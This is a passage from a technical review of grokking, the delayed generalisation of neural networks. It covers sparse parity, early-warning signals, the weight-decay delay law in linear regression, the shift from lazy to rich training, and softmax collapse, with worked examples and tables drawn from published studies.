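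Barak and colleagues explain the success with a simple case, a single neuron whose weights all start at 1. They write the bits as +1 and −1, so the parity is the product of the k relevant bits. With a simplified loss, the average push that training gives to the weight of bit i is the correlation between the parity multiplied by bit i and whether the neuron is active, which depends on a majority vote of all the bits. Multiplying the parity by bit i leaves a product of k − 1 bits if bit i is relevant, because the bit cancels, and gives a product of k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant. A majority vote correlates more strongly with the shorter product, and Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap.

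When two of five bits matter, the push is +3/16 on each relevant weight and −1/16 on each of the others. The first step therefore begins to separate the relevant positions from the rest, even though a single neuron of this kind cannot compute parity. With real batches, random variation partly hides the push, and the network needs many steps to average out that variation.

A second idealised network shows why the score stays flat meanwhile. It divides the input into k groups with one relevant bit in each, adds up the weighted bits within each group, and multiplies the k sums. Take three groups of 101 bits, with every weight starting at 1. On average, training leaves the irrelevant weights alone and makes each relevant weight w grow at a rate equal to the product of the other two, so that

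dw/dt = w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t),

where t runs from 0 to 1 over the whole of training. In each group, the 100 irrelevant bits add up to a random number that is typically around 10 or −10, and the relevant bit determines the sign of the sum reliably only when its weight is well above that. A normal approximation gives these accuracies:

| Share of training time | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
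|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
| 80% | 5 | 52.8% |
| 90% | 10 | 65.9% |
| 95% | 20 | 93.5% |

The weight doubles in the first half of training, while accuracy rises by 0.2 percentage points. Barak and colleagues prove that, when k is at least 3, the share of training time this kind of network spends with an error of at least 49% approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

In ordinary networks they tracked the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value. A weight pushed steadily in one direction eventually moves further than one that drifts at random, so this distance can reveal the push even to someone who doesn't know which positions count. The distance grew while loss and accuracy were flat, and its growth was clearly distinguishable from random drift.

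However, they define a progress measure broadly, as any quantity in the state of training that helps predict how long success will take. They point out that even a program trying every possible set in a fixed order has a progress measure, its place in the list, although it has learned nothing useful until it reaches the right set. The restricted and excluded loss meet a stricter standard, because they measure parts of the mechanism that later solves the task.

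### A late jump without memorisation

These experiments draw new strings at every training step. There are about 10¹⁵ possible 50-bit strings, so a network is almost never trained on the same one twice and has no fixed training set to memorise. Training and test accuracy move together, staying flat and then rising. Grokking requires a gap between the two, so this is not grokking, but the jump comes just as late, and there is no memorised solution that could mask earlier progress.

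The irrelevant weights interfere with the relevant ones, so they might be masking an ability of another sort, but ablation cannot establish this here. Deleting all the irrelevant weights from the idealised network gives 100% accuracy halfway through training, but it also gives 100% at the very start, when all the weights are equal and the network has learned nothing. Knowing which three weights to keep already solves the task, so the ablation supplies the ability it is supposed to detect. In the addition network, by contrast, specifying the five frequencies revealed very little of the solution.

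A fairer test ranks the weights by size without using the answer. In the idealised network, the relevant weights are the largest as soon as training begins. In the ordinary networks that Barak and colleagues plotted, the loss started to fall only once the relevant weights had grown larger than all the others. So during the plateau these networks had a partial ability, a signal that was growing but still too weak to determine the output.

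Grokking appears when the number of examples is limited. Barak and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden neurons repeatedly on a fixed set of strings. With a large set, training and test error fell together, and with a very small one the network never generalised. With a set of intermediate size, it fitted the training strings first and generalised much later. Weight decay allowed it to generalise from fewer strings, although too much prevented it from learning at all. Memorisation thus explains the early rise in training accuracy, but the delay before the network finds the general solution can occur without memorisation.

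In very wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the k-th power, the error fell steadily from the start, so the wait is not inherent in the task either.

### Signals that come before the jump

Tracking the weights at the relevant positions and choosing key frequencies from a finished network both require knowing the solution. Several researchers have looked for warning signs that don't require this knowledge.

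Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, tried to predict grokking from the training loss alone. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the addition table modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each combination, they compared the strength of oscillations in the training loss over the first 400 steps with validation accuracy at step 10,000. Charts of the two measures looked similar, and they propose using early oscillation to find promising settings with little compute. It is a rough guide, since they also found that large learning rates increase oscillation without directly producing generalisation. It also doesn't predict when a network will generalise, only whether it will do so within the 10,000 steps.

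*Less is More* (2025) uses the network's internal states. Each state is a long list of numbers, but the states near it may vary in only a few independent directions. The number of these directions is the local dimension, which can be estimated from the distances between a state and its two nearest neighbours. In small transformers learning addition modulo 197, the average local dimension rose for a few thousand steps. It then fell in the networks that generalised, but stayed mostly flat in those that trained on only 10% or 15% of the table and had not generalised after 60,000 steps. The estimate needs no validation examples, which makes it useful for monitoring. But the fall coincided with the start of the rise in validation accuracy, so it detects the change but gives little advance warning.

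Earlier signals tend to give only a rough idea of when generalisation will happen. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measures whether the order of training steps matters. Xu trains a model on batch A and then B, trains it again from the same starting weights on B and then A, and compares the two results. A large difference means the loss surface has become strongly curved. On SCAN, a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, 12 of 13 runs generalised, and in 11 of those the difference rose between 800 and 112,000 steps beforehand. In two runs with the same learning rate, it rose at step 1,500, but one run generalised at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

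Xu also reports that a power law relating the lead time to the time of the jump fits very well. But the lead time is the time of the jump minus the time of the signal, so whenever the signal comes very early, the lead time nearly equals the time of the jump and a good fit is inevitable. The signal may also give false alarms. Xu's alarm requires the measure to rise tenfold and reach a minimum level, and in earlier experiments on modular arithmetic the measure rose 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not generalise.

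*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) forecasts the time remaining before the jump from a measure of how evenly a network spreads over its possible directions. The forecast explains about 54% of the variation. Its average warning of 12,000 steps is counted from when the prediction first comes within 20% of the true value, which can be identified only after the jump. The formula was also fitted only to runs that generalised, so the fit doesn't show how it would behave on runs that didn't.

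### Forecasting individual runs

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested forecasts more strictly. Each forecast had to give a range of training steps in advance, and Howe counted false alarms by applying the forecasting rules to networks that could not acquire the ability. Howe preregistered the study, publishing the rules and pass marks before running the experiments they applied to.

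The ability was induction, or continuing a repeated sequence. If B followed A earlier in a text, a network with this ability predicts B when A appears again. Small transformers do this with two attention heads in successive layers. A previous-token head records at each position which symbol came just before it, and an induction head uses these records to find what followed A the last time. Howe's alarm went off when a previous-token head in the first layer reached a set strength.

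Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. All of them acquired induction, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Another 15 networks could not acquire it, either because their training text had no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, or about 15% of the training up to that point. The order of the alarms closely matched the order in which the networks acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). A rule based on the training loss ranked the networks equally well, but its alarm came only 50 steps ahead.

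After setting the forecast range on 15 of the networks, Howe tested it on the other 15 and then on new set-ups:

| Test | Forecasts that held | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Other seeds, same set-up | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

The predicted range was 300 steps wide, much narrower than the 1,750 steps between the earliest and latest networks. But the fixed delay did not suit every training procedure, since halving the learning rate more than doubled the time between the alarm and the ability. Howe therefore replaced the delay with a proportion, predicting that the ability would appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step at which the alarm occurred. This held in all five runs at a new learning rate, but it is less precise, since an alarm at step 5,000 gives a range of 1,250 steps, from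 5,550 to 6,800.

Grokking itself was harder to forecast. Howe analysed 466 earlier runs. On images of handwritten digits, one forecaster gave a median of 10,400 steps' warning, but on modular arithmetic no rule kept false alarms down to 5%. Some of the arithmetic networks had formed the right internal structure but were blocked from generalising, and they showed more apparent progress than successful networks before their jump. Mehendale and Chopra's measure of periodic weights had a similar problem.

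Howe's and Xu's papers are single-author preprints, and their results still need independent replication. Howe's preregistration is in the author's own public repository, and no outside body vouches for it. The successful forecasts concern one ability in small networks whose mechanism researchers already understood.

### A precursor need not be the ability

A successful forecast shows that something in the network reliably comes before the ability under the conditions tested. This precursor may be part of the later mechanism, as a previous-token head is, or it may form for other reasons.

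Howe demonstrated this by designing a language in which knowing the previous symbol helps to predict the next one even without repetition. On this language, the alarm went off in all ten networks that Howe had prevented from acquiring induction. Also requiring an early sign of copying in the output removed these false alarms. In the networks that could acquire induction, the combined alarm came a median of 1,900 steps before the jump. It was more reliable partly because it didn't depend on internal structure alone.

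The same separation occurs in a public language model. Howe examined versions of OLMo-2, from the research institute AllenAI, saved during training. After 1 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read), the model had a previous-token head but no advantage on repeated sequences. The next version Howe tested, at 21 billion tokens, had the advantage. The early version contained one component of induction, which is at most a partial ability. A forecast is about what further training will produce, so it cannot settle whether the early version could already have copied sequences with some help.

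## Linear regression: how weight decay sets the delay

Linear regression can also grok, and a short calculation gives the delay from the training settings. A linear model multiplies each of its features by a weight and adds up the results. It has no layers, and its features, which are the input numbers or fixed functions of them, stay the same throughout training. Linear regression with weight decay is called ridge regression.

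### Two weights and one training example

Suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the right answer is always 2x₁, so the ideal weights are 2 and 0. The training set contains one example, with x₁ = 10, x₂ = 0 and the answer 20. The weights start at 0 and 3. The loss is half the squared error, η is 0.001 and λ is 1.

Because x₂ is 0 in the training example, w₂ has no effect on the training prediction, and the loss never pushes on it. The loss does push on w₁, which settles near 1.98 within 100 steps. Weight decay keeps it slightly below 2. The only thing that changes w₂ is weight decay, which takes off a thousandth at each step. The last column below shows what the model predicts for a new input with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 10, for which the right answer is also 20:

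| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Training prediction | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 30 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2.71 | 19.8 | 46.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.98 | 1.10 | 19.8 | 30.8 |
| 2,000 | 1.98 | 0.41 | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| 4,600 | 1.98 | 0.03 | 19.8 | 20.1 |

The model fits its training example by step 100 but needs thousands more steps to get the new one right. The error on the new input falls smoothly throughout, but a plateau appears if one counts a prediction as correct only when it is within 1 of the right answer. By that measure, the new prediction is wrong until about step 3,200 and right afterwards, although nothing special happens to the weights at that point. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) reports the same in larger linear models, where the plateau appeared when the models were scored by the share of predictions within a fixed margin.

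### The general law

A realistic model has many weights, which together form a vector θ, and its prediction for an input x is the product θ·x. With n training examples, one step of gradient descent is

θ ← θ − (η/n) Σᵢ (θ·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ − ηλθ.

The middle term is a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by some number. The loss can therefore move θ only in directions that combinations of the training inputs can reach. If there are more weights than training examples, some directions are out of reach. One can split θ into a part within reach, θ∥, and a part θ⊥ that is orthogonal (at right angles) to every training input. Orthogonal means that θ⊥·xᵢ = 0 for every training example, so θ⊥ has no influence on the training predictions. Only weight decay acts on it:

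θ⊥ ← (1 − ηλ) θ⊥.

After t steps, a share (1 − ηλ)ᵗ of it is left. If the test error is proportional to the square of its length, the error shrinks as (1 − ηλ)²ᵗ, and a fall by a factor R takes

t = ln R / (−2 ln(1 − ηλ)) ≈ ln R / (2ηλ)

steps. With η = 0.001, reducing the test error by a factor of 10,000 takes about 4,600 steps at λ = 1 and about 46,000 at λ = 0.1. In the example above, w₂ is the orthogonal part, and it shrinks by a factor of 100 in 4,600 steps, which reduces its contribution to the squared error by a factor of 10,000. Without weight decay it would stay at 3 for ever.

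The fitted part usually moves much faster. In a direction where the average squared size of the training inputs is h, the gap between θ∥ and its final value is multiplied by 1 − η(h + λ) at each step. In the example h is 100, so w₁ closes about 10% of its gap at each step while w₂ loses 0.1%. Grokking depends on this difference in speed. If h were no larger than λ, the model would fit and generalise at a similar pace, and weight decay would keep the fitted weight at or below half its correct value.

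The delay also depends on the starting weights, but only logarithmically. Starting w₂ at 30 instead of 3 would have added about 2,300 steps, and starting it at 0 would have removed the delay. Xu and colleagues note that when λ is small, training ends close to the solution the model would have found without weight decay by starting from zero. So in this model the error on new inputs comes from the part of the random starting weights that fitting the training examples does not change, and not from anything the model stored while fitting them.

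Many optimisers also use momentum, which carries a share β of each step over into the next. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, calculated that momentum shortens the delay to about (1 − β) times its original length if it includes the weight decay term. If the optimiser applies weight decay directly to the weights, as many now do, momentum has no such effect. With β = 0.95, the orthogonal part shrank by about 0.21% per step when momentum included weight decay and 0.01% when it did not. Two runs with the same η and λ can therefore differ about twentyfold in how long they take to generalise.

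### When the remaining error is small

Weight decay pushes θ⊥ towards zero even when its correct value is not zero. Suppose the correct answer in the example were 2x₁ + x₂, so that w₂ should be 1. The training example would be the same, and w₂ would still decline from 3. The new prediction would be nearly right at about step 1,100, when w₂ passed 1, but w₂ would continue towards 0 and the model would end up predicting 19.8 instead of 30. The law therefore gives the time θ⊥ takes to decay to near zero, but the model then generalises well only if the true rule needs little weight in the directions that the training set misses.

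Kim gives one set of conditions that guarantees this. The answers must follow a linear rule exactly, without noise, and the rule's weight vector must be a linear combination of the training inputs. The final error is then proportional to λ² when λ is small. In the first example, this error comes from the gap between 19.8 and 20, and cutting λ tenfold would reduce the square of that gap about a hundredfold. Kim shows that when the conditions fail, the test error may dip below its final value and then rise again, as it does with the rule 2x₁ + x₂.

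Xu and colleagues prove a result that doesn't require the rule to lie within reach of the training inputs. They too assume noise-free answers from a linear rule, with features of limited size and random starting weights. They also need enough training examples for the size of the rule's weights and the accuracy wanted, sufficiently more weights than examples, and a small enough λ. They then choose a small error ε and a level c that is at least as large, and show that three things happen with high probability:

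- The training error falls below ε and stays there from a step that depends on the data and the learning rate, with a bound that does not involve λ.
- The test error stays above c until at least a step proportional to 1/(ηλ).
- The test error eventually falls below ε for good.

Making λ smaller can therefore make the delay arbitrarily long. The last part of the proof uses the standard result that a model with small weights cannot do much worse on new inputs than on its training inputs, if there are enough training inputs. Xu and colleagues describe theirs as the first proof to cover all three stages.

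In their main experiments they trained models with 1,000 weights on 100 examples, with η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, and counted an error of 0.01 as success. Their formulas predict that fitting ends by about step 1,500 and that generalisation comes no earlier than about step 12,000. When they varied the settings one at a time, the measured times changed as the formulas predict. Noisy answers remain an open problem. With their methods, a very small λ might prevent generalisation altogether when the answers are noisy, instead of delaying it.

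### The same law in neural networks

In a neural network, the output is not a weighted sum of fixed features, so no part of the weights stays orthogonal to the training data throughout training. Even so, the time to generalise is often inversely proportional to the weight decay λ.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and found that the relation held over roughly two orders of magnitude of λ. Some random starts were consistently slower than others, but each followed the same pattern.

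They also offer a general explanation based on the weight norm. For each norm, they searched for the weights that fit the training data best and plotted the training and test losses. The training loss is high for small norms and close to zero for all large ones, so its curve is shaped like an L. The test loss is lowest at an intermediate norm and rises on both sides, like a U. A network that starts with a large norm quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training set, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the norm until the test loss is low. If the norm shrinks exponentially, this takes a time proportional to ln(w₀/w_c)/λ, where w₀ is the starting norm and w_c is the norm at which the test loss is lowest. This is the law for linear regression with the norm of the whole network in place of θ⊥.

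If that is right, starting with larger weights should produce grokking on tasks where it does not normally occur. Liu and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits on which networks normally generalise straight away. They used only 1,000 of the images and enlarged the initial weights, by a factor of nine in the runs where they varied weight decay. The network fitted its training images early and improved on the test images much later. For λ between about 0.1 and 1, the delay was again proportional to 1/λ. Stronger weight decay interfered with training, and with much weaker decay the networks generalised sooner than this relationship predicts. Enlarging the initial weights also delayed generalisation in networks trained to judge whether film reviews were positive, but the delay was short and the improvement gradual.

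Liu and colleagues also removed the delay by starting the addition network with weights at 80% of their usual size and holding the norm constant during training. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together. In the ordinary run, the norm grew while the network was fitting its training pairs and later fell below its starting value. The large weights therefore came partly from training, whereas in linear regression they come entirely from initialisation.

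*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a preprint mainly by researchers at a company in Hanoi, reports 293 runs, most of them on modular addition. Across these runs, the delay varied inversely with λ (R² = 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit) and with η (R² = 0.92). At λ = 1 and η = 0.001, ten transformers trained on half the addition table modulo 97 took an average of 1,840 steps to reach 99% test accuracy, about 1,000 more than they took to fit the training set.

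Those ten networks used AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the size of each weight's step separately. With the same η and λ, plain gradient descent on small batches of examples did not fit the training set, because weight decay shrank all the weights almost to zero first. The law therefore holds only up to some strength of weight decay, which depends on the optimiser. Beyond that, more weight decay stops a network from learning instead of making it generalise sooner.

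Kim looked for the law in a small network that adds modulo 17, with initial weights five times the usual size. In one run, the network fitted its 158 training pairs after about 400 steps and reached 90% test accuracy after about 10,500. Kim then tried 27 combinations of learning rate (η), weight decay (λ) and momentum (β). Among the runs that reached 90% in the time allowed, the number of steps they took was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). Every run used the same initial weights and training pairs, so the result shows how the settings affect one network, but not how much the number of steps would vary with other weights or pairs.

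A more general theory is beginning to appear. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for delayed generalisation in a broad class of networks. Generalisation is delayed if the training error becomes small before the oscillations of the learned function die down.

### Why the weight norm is not enough

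Several results show that the total norm of a network's weights leaves out much of what determines the delay, so the delay is not simply the time the weights take to shrink. Liu and colleagues' experiment with a constant norm does support that simpler explanation, because the delay nearly vanished when they changed the norm.

Kim's linear model shows most clearly that the delay depends on how much weight lies in directions that affect predictions on new inputs but that the training set does not fix. The model has 60 weights, its inputs vary in only 20 directions, and it trains on 8 examples. The training examples fix 8 directions of the weight vector. Another 12 affect predictions on new inputs but not on the training set, and the remaining 40 affect no predictions. Weight decay shrinks the 12 and the 40 at the same rate, but of these only the 12 affect generalisation, which Kim confirmed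 by changing the weights along each group in turn. Adding a large amount of weight in the 40 directions would therefore raise the norm without changing the test error or the delay.

Truong and colleagues' figures for individual runs support the same conclusion. For each of the ten networks at λ = 1, they calculated a delay from the measured rate of shrinkage and the norms at the start and end. The average, 1,251 steps, is close to the measured 1,000. But across the ten networks, the correlation between calculated and measured delays is only about 0.02. With so few runs, and times recorded in multiples of 200 steps, a modest relation could have gone unnoticed. Still, the norm gives the right order of magnitude here without explaining why one network took 800 steps and another 1,400.

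Truong and colleagues found that the squared norm fell by about 0.14% per step towards its final level. Weight decay alone shrinks the weights by ηλ, or 0.1%, per step, so it shrinks their squares by 0.2%. The networks therefore lost their excess weight more slowly than they would have under weight decay alone, possibly because the training loss was still maintaining part of the memorised solution, which faded only gradually. Truong and colleagues conclude instead that AdamW speeds up the shrinkage, because they compare the 0.14% for the squared norm with the 0.1% for the weights themselves.

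The product ηλ cannot fully explain the delay either. Nanda and colleagues used the same learning rate and weight decay for their main addition network, but it took about 10,000 steps to start generalising. The network trained on 30% of its table instead of half, and Kim's formula for the shrinkage rate does not include the number of training examples.

Other penalties on the weights can take the place of weight decay. Kim cites 2025 work by Pascal Notsawo and colleagues, who found delayed generalisation with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, on predicting a property of molecules, the test loss dropped late without weight decay, as it did in the division run.

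Liu and colleagues explain grokking partly by the norm, but they attribute its being much more pronounced in arithmetic than in image recognition to what the network must learn about its inputs. The raw pixels of a digit are already a good basis for recognising it, whereas the symbols in an addition table are arbitrary and of no use until the network has arranged them in some order. A linear model doesn't learn such an arrangement, because its features are fixed.

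### What was hidden at the moment of overfitting

At step 100, the two-weight model fitted its training example but was badly wrong on the new input. Deleting the orthogonal part at that moment, by setting w₂ to 0, would have immediately changed its prediction for the new input from 46.9 to 19.8 without changing its training prediction.

Kim carried out a milder version of this intervention on the model with 60 weights. At step 3,000, long after the model had fitted its training examples, Kim multiplied the component in the 12 relevant directions by factors between 0.03 and 30, adjusting the momentum to match. The training predictions did not change beyond rounding error, but the time at which the component fell below a set threshold moved by the amount the theory predicts. Multiplying the component by 30 delayed the crossing by about 1,630 steps, and multiplying it by 0.03 brought the crossing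 forward by about 1,680. Because the model is exactly solvable, the experiment mainly checks the algebra and the code, but it also shows that this one component controls the delay.

Kim never set θ⊥ to zero, so the effect of deleting it completely is an inference, though a safe one for a linear model. The prediction is θ∥·x + θ⊥·x, so deleting θ⊥ leaves only θ∥·x. Once θ∥ has settled, deletion immediately gives the test error that the model would otherwise have reached thousands of steps later. Whether that error is low depends on the conditions described earlier. With the rule 2x₁ + x₂, both deletion and further training would give 19.8 where the correct answer is 30. For deletion to work fully, θ∥ must also have settled in every direction that matters for new inputs. In a direction where the training inputs hardly vary, a weight that hasn't settled adds little to the training loss, so a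 model can seem to have fitted its data slightly before deletion would work fully.

In sparse parity, knowing which weights to delete already solved the task. Here the experimenter can identify θ⊥ from the training inputs alone, without the answers or any test data. Deleting θ⊥ at step 0 would leave both weights at 0, and the model would predict 0 instead of 20. The correct prediction at step 100 therefore depends on something the model learned in the first 100 steps.

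Deleting w₂ does not change w₁, which the model had already learned from the training example and which is the only weight the true rule needs. One could object that the deletion merely finishes the training in another way, and for w₂ this is correct. The single training example fits 2x₁ + 3x₂ as well as 2x₁, so the choice of 0 over 3 for w₂ comes from weight decay or from whoever deletes the weight.

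From about step 100, then, this model has a masked ability, because θ∥ contains the general solution but θ⊥ overrides it. Fitting the training set and finding the general solution are the same process in this model, and both finish early. The rest of training only removes the interference from θ⊥. The test score can therefore rise late without the model forming a new circuit or learning anything new during the delay.

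This conclusion does not carry over to neural networks as easily as the 1/λ law does. Kim has not tried the interventions on a nonlinear network. In the network that adds modulo 17, Kim tracked the component in the directions that were free at step 2,000 through the rest of training, and it shrank several times more slowly than the test loss. Kim takes this as a sign that the network's features were still changing, so that different directions mattered later. If so, deleting the component at step 2,000 might not have revealed a finished solution, because the network was still building one, as Nanda and colleagues' addition network was for most of the delay before it generalised.

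## Polynomial regression: grokking without weight decay

A linear model needs weight decay to grok, because nothing else moves the weights that its training examples don't constrain. In a neural network, training can also change the features, and if they change slowly, generalisation comes late even without weight decay. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a small two-layer network that learns a polynomial by plain gradient descent.

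### Lazy and rich training

When training moves a weight slightly, the output changes by the size of the move multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. As long as all the weights stay close to their starting values w₀, these derivatives hardly change, and

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where ∇f is the list of derivatives. This is a linear model whose fixed features are the derivatives at w₀. Training is lazy while the approximation holds. It is rich when the weights move far enough to change the derivatives, so that the network learns new features.

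A network with one weight shows what determines whether training is lazy. Suppose its output is α(w² − 1), w starts at 1, and the right output is 1. The derivative of the output with respect to w is 2αw. If α is 100, w only has to grow to 1.005, which changes the derivative by half a per cent. If α is 0.1, w has to reach 3.3, and the derivative more than triples. A large output scale α therefore makes training lazy. Large initial weights have the same effect.

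A lazy network's predictions for new inputs depend on the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′). The kernel is large when a training step that changes the output for x also changes the output for x′. If it is large for the wrong pairs of inputs, the network can fit its training set and still predict poorly on new inputs.

### Learning a quadratic rule

In Kumar and colleagues' task, each input x is a list of D random numbers, and the right answer is ½(β · x)², where β is a fixed direction that the network has to find. The network has N neurons, each with its own weight vector wᵢ:

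f(x) = (α/N) Σᵢ [wᵢ · x + (ε/2)(wᵢ · x)²].

The rule is purely quadratic, so the first term in the bracket does not help the network learn it. But when ε is small, the network's initial features strongly favour linear functions. Thus α determines how lazy the training is, and ε determines how well the initial features suit the task.

Kumar and colleagues cite earlier theory that a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn such a rule, while a network that changes its features needs only on the order of D. Between these limits, the network can fit its training set with its initial features, but it cannot generalise until it finds better ones. In their runs, the training loss fell first while the test loss rose. After one or two thousand epochs, the weight vectors began to line up with β and the test loss fell.

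Kumar and colleagues name three conditions for such a delay, and they varied each of them:

- *The network starts lazy.* Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering it enough removed the delay. With a very large α, the final test loss was poor because the features hardly changed.
- *The initial features suit the task badly.* In one experiment, they replaced the right answers with functions ranked by how strongly the initial kernel represents them. On the first of these functions, training and test loss fell together. On the 70th the network grokked, and on the 100th it never generalised.
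- *The training set has an intermediate size.* The network failed with 50 examples, grokked with 120 and generalised without delay with 500.

Networks with worse initial features sometimes ended with a *lower* test loss, since they could not get by without learning new ones.

A network can leave the lazy regime even without weight decay. In lazy training, the squared distance the weights travel is roughly yᵀK⁻¹y, where y is the vector of training answers and K is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. This distance is larger when the features suit the answers less well, so fitting a hard task moves the weights out of the region where the linear approximation holds.

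### What the weight norm leaves out

In this experiment the weight norm grew during training. It also grew in a network that Kumar and colleagues trained on addition modulo 23, again with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Liu and colleagues' explanation, in which a network generalises once its norm has shrunk to a suitable level, cannot account for these results, because both networks generalised with a larger norm than they started with.

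Kumar and colleagues accept Liu and colleagues' finding that large initial weights cause a delay, but they attribute the delay to lazy training. To test this, they varied α while keeping the size of the initial weights fixed. A small enough α eliminated the delay on MNIST with enlarged initial weights, and also in a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. In another experiment, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 eliminated the delay, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. They suggest, more tentatively, that weight decay helps by forcing the features to change sooner.

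Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, add a general objection. In many common networks, multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies every logit by the same power of c. The highest logit stays the highest, so the network's answers don't change. Such a network can therefore give the same answers at any weight norm, so the norm alone cannot determine whether it generalises, though it can still affect how training proceeds.

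### A proof of the late change

Lyu and colleagues go on to prove that large initial weights combined with small weight decay produce a lazy phase followed by an abrupt change of solution. The initial weights are a fixed list of numbers θ̄ multiplied by a large factor, which they also call α. For a long time, training does little except shrink them:

θ(t) ≈ α e^(−λt) θ̄,

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The norm changes a great deal, but the direction of θ hardly changes. As long as the factor α e^(−λt) is large, a tiny change of direction is enough to fit the training set, so the network behaves like a lazy one. This phase ends when the factor approaches 1, at

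t ≈ (ln α)/λ.

Slightly before this time, the network makes the predictions of the lazy solution, and slightly after it, the weights are close to a candidate for the smallest-norm solution that fits the training set. The change looks sudden because "slightly" can mean any fixed percentage of t, however small, if α is large enough. The theorem shows only that the candidate satisfies a necessary condition for having the smallest norm, so it may not have it.

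In one of their examples, the model sees 5% of the cells in a multiplication table with 97 rows and columns. They prove that, as α grows, the lazy solution reproduces the cells the model has seen and their mirror images, and fills every other cell with zero. The later solution can complete the table because it uses the fact that all the rows are multiples of a single row. In the experiment, gradient descent fitted the visible cells in about 10 steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million.

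The late solution can be worse than the early one. Lyu and colleagues designed a classification task that suited the early solution and trained a network on 32 examples. Its test accuracy reached 100%, then fell to nearly 50% with further training. They call this "misgrokking".

They also trained a two-layer network on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. With a weight decay of 0.0001, test accuracy jumped after about ten million steps. Without weight decay, the network still generalised, but gradually, between about t = 10¹⁰⁰ and t = 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. They could reach such times only by increasing the learning rate as the loss fell, so they would not have seen this network generalise at an ordinary learning rate.

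### How rounding can stop a network from learning

Experiments have nevertheless produced grokking without weight decay. Thilak and Littwin (2022) found in *The Slingshot Mechanism* that, without explicit regularisation, grokking occurred almost only at the onset of slingshots, which are recurring bursts of instability late in training. Slingshots arise with adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, but Kumar and colleagues' networks grokked with plain gradient descent, so slingshots cannot explain every case of grokking.

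In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) asked why so many networks fail to grok without regularisation. They traced the failure to the way computers round numbers.

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all its logits reduces the cross-entropy loss. For example, if there are 113 possible answers and the correct answer's logit is 5 higher than each of the others, the loss is 0.56. Doubling every logit reduces it to 0.005 without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues found that, after the network had fitted the training set, its updates pointed largely in the direction that scales up the logits, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer (1 would mean the same direction).

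Eventually the right answer's logit leads by so much that rounding removes the wrong answers from the softmax sum, which has one term per answer. If the right answer's term is scaled to 1, a wrong answer whose logit is 22 lower contributes e⁻²², or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. All 112 wrong answers together contribute about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and in the usual 32-bit arithmetic, adding that to 1 gives exactly 1. The loss on the example is then exactly zero, and so is the part of the gradient that comes from the right answer. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

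The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers on modular addition without regularisation and counted the examples affected by the collapse. Generalisation stopped when the collapse began. With 64-bit arithmetic, the collapse began later and the networks generalised further. With small training sets, it began before test accuracy had improved at all, even in 64-bit arithmetic. To check the cause, the researchers set the correct answer's part of the gradient to zero, and generalisation stopped in much the same way.

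They also tried two remedies. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x < 0.

With 40% of the addition table modulo 113 for training, a network with the ordinary softmax stayed at chance on the test pairs. The same network with StableMax grokked without weight decay, while its weight norm rose substantially. The second remedy removes from each gradient g the part that points along the weights themselves:

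g⊥ = g − [(θ · g)/(θ · θ)] θ.

This prevents training from merely scaling up the network. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 then reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. Most of the usual delay in this task therefore seems to come from steps that enlarge the logits without changing any answers.

### Reconciling the results with Nanda and colleagues

Nanda and colleagues' addition network never generalised without regularisation. The experiments differ in the loss they used and in the amount of data:

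| Experiment without weight decay | Loss | Training data | Generalised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues, addition mod 113 | Cross-entropy | 30% | No |
| Prieto and colleagues, addition mod 113 | Cross-entropy | 40% | No |
| The same network with StableMax | Modified cross-entropy | 40% | Yes, late |
| Power and colleagues, division mod 97 | Cross-entropy | 50% | Yes, very late |
| Kumar and colleagues, addition mod 23 | Squared error | 90% | Yes, late |

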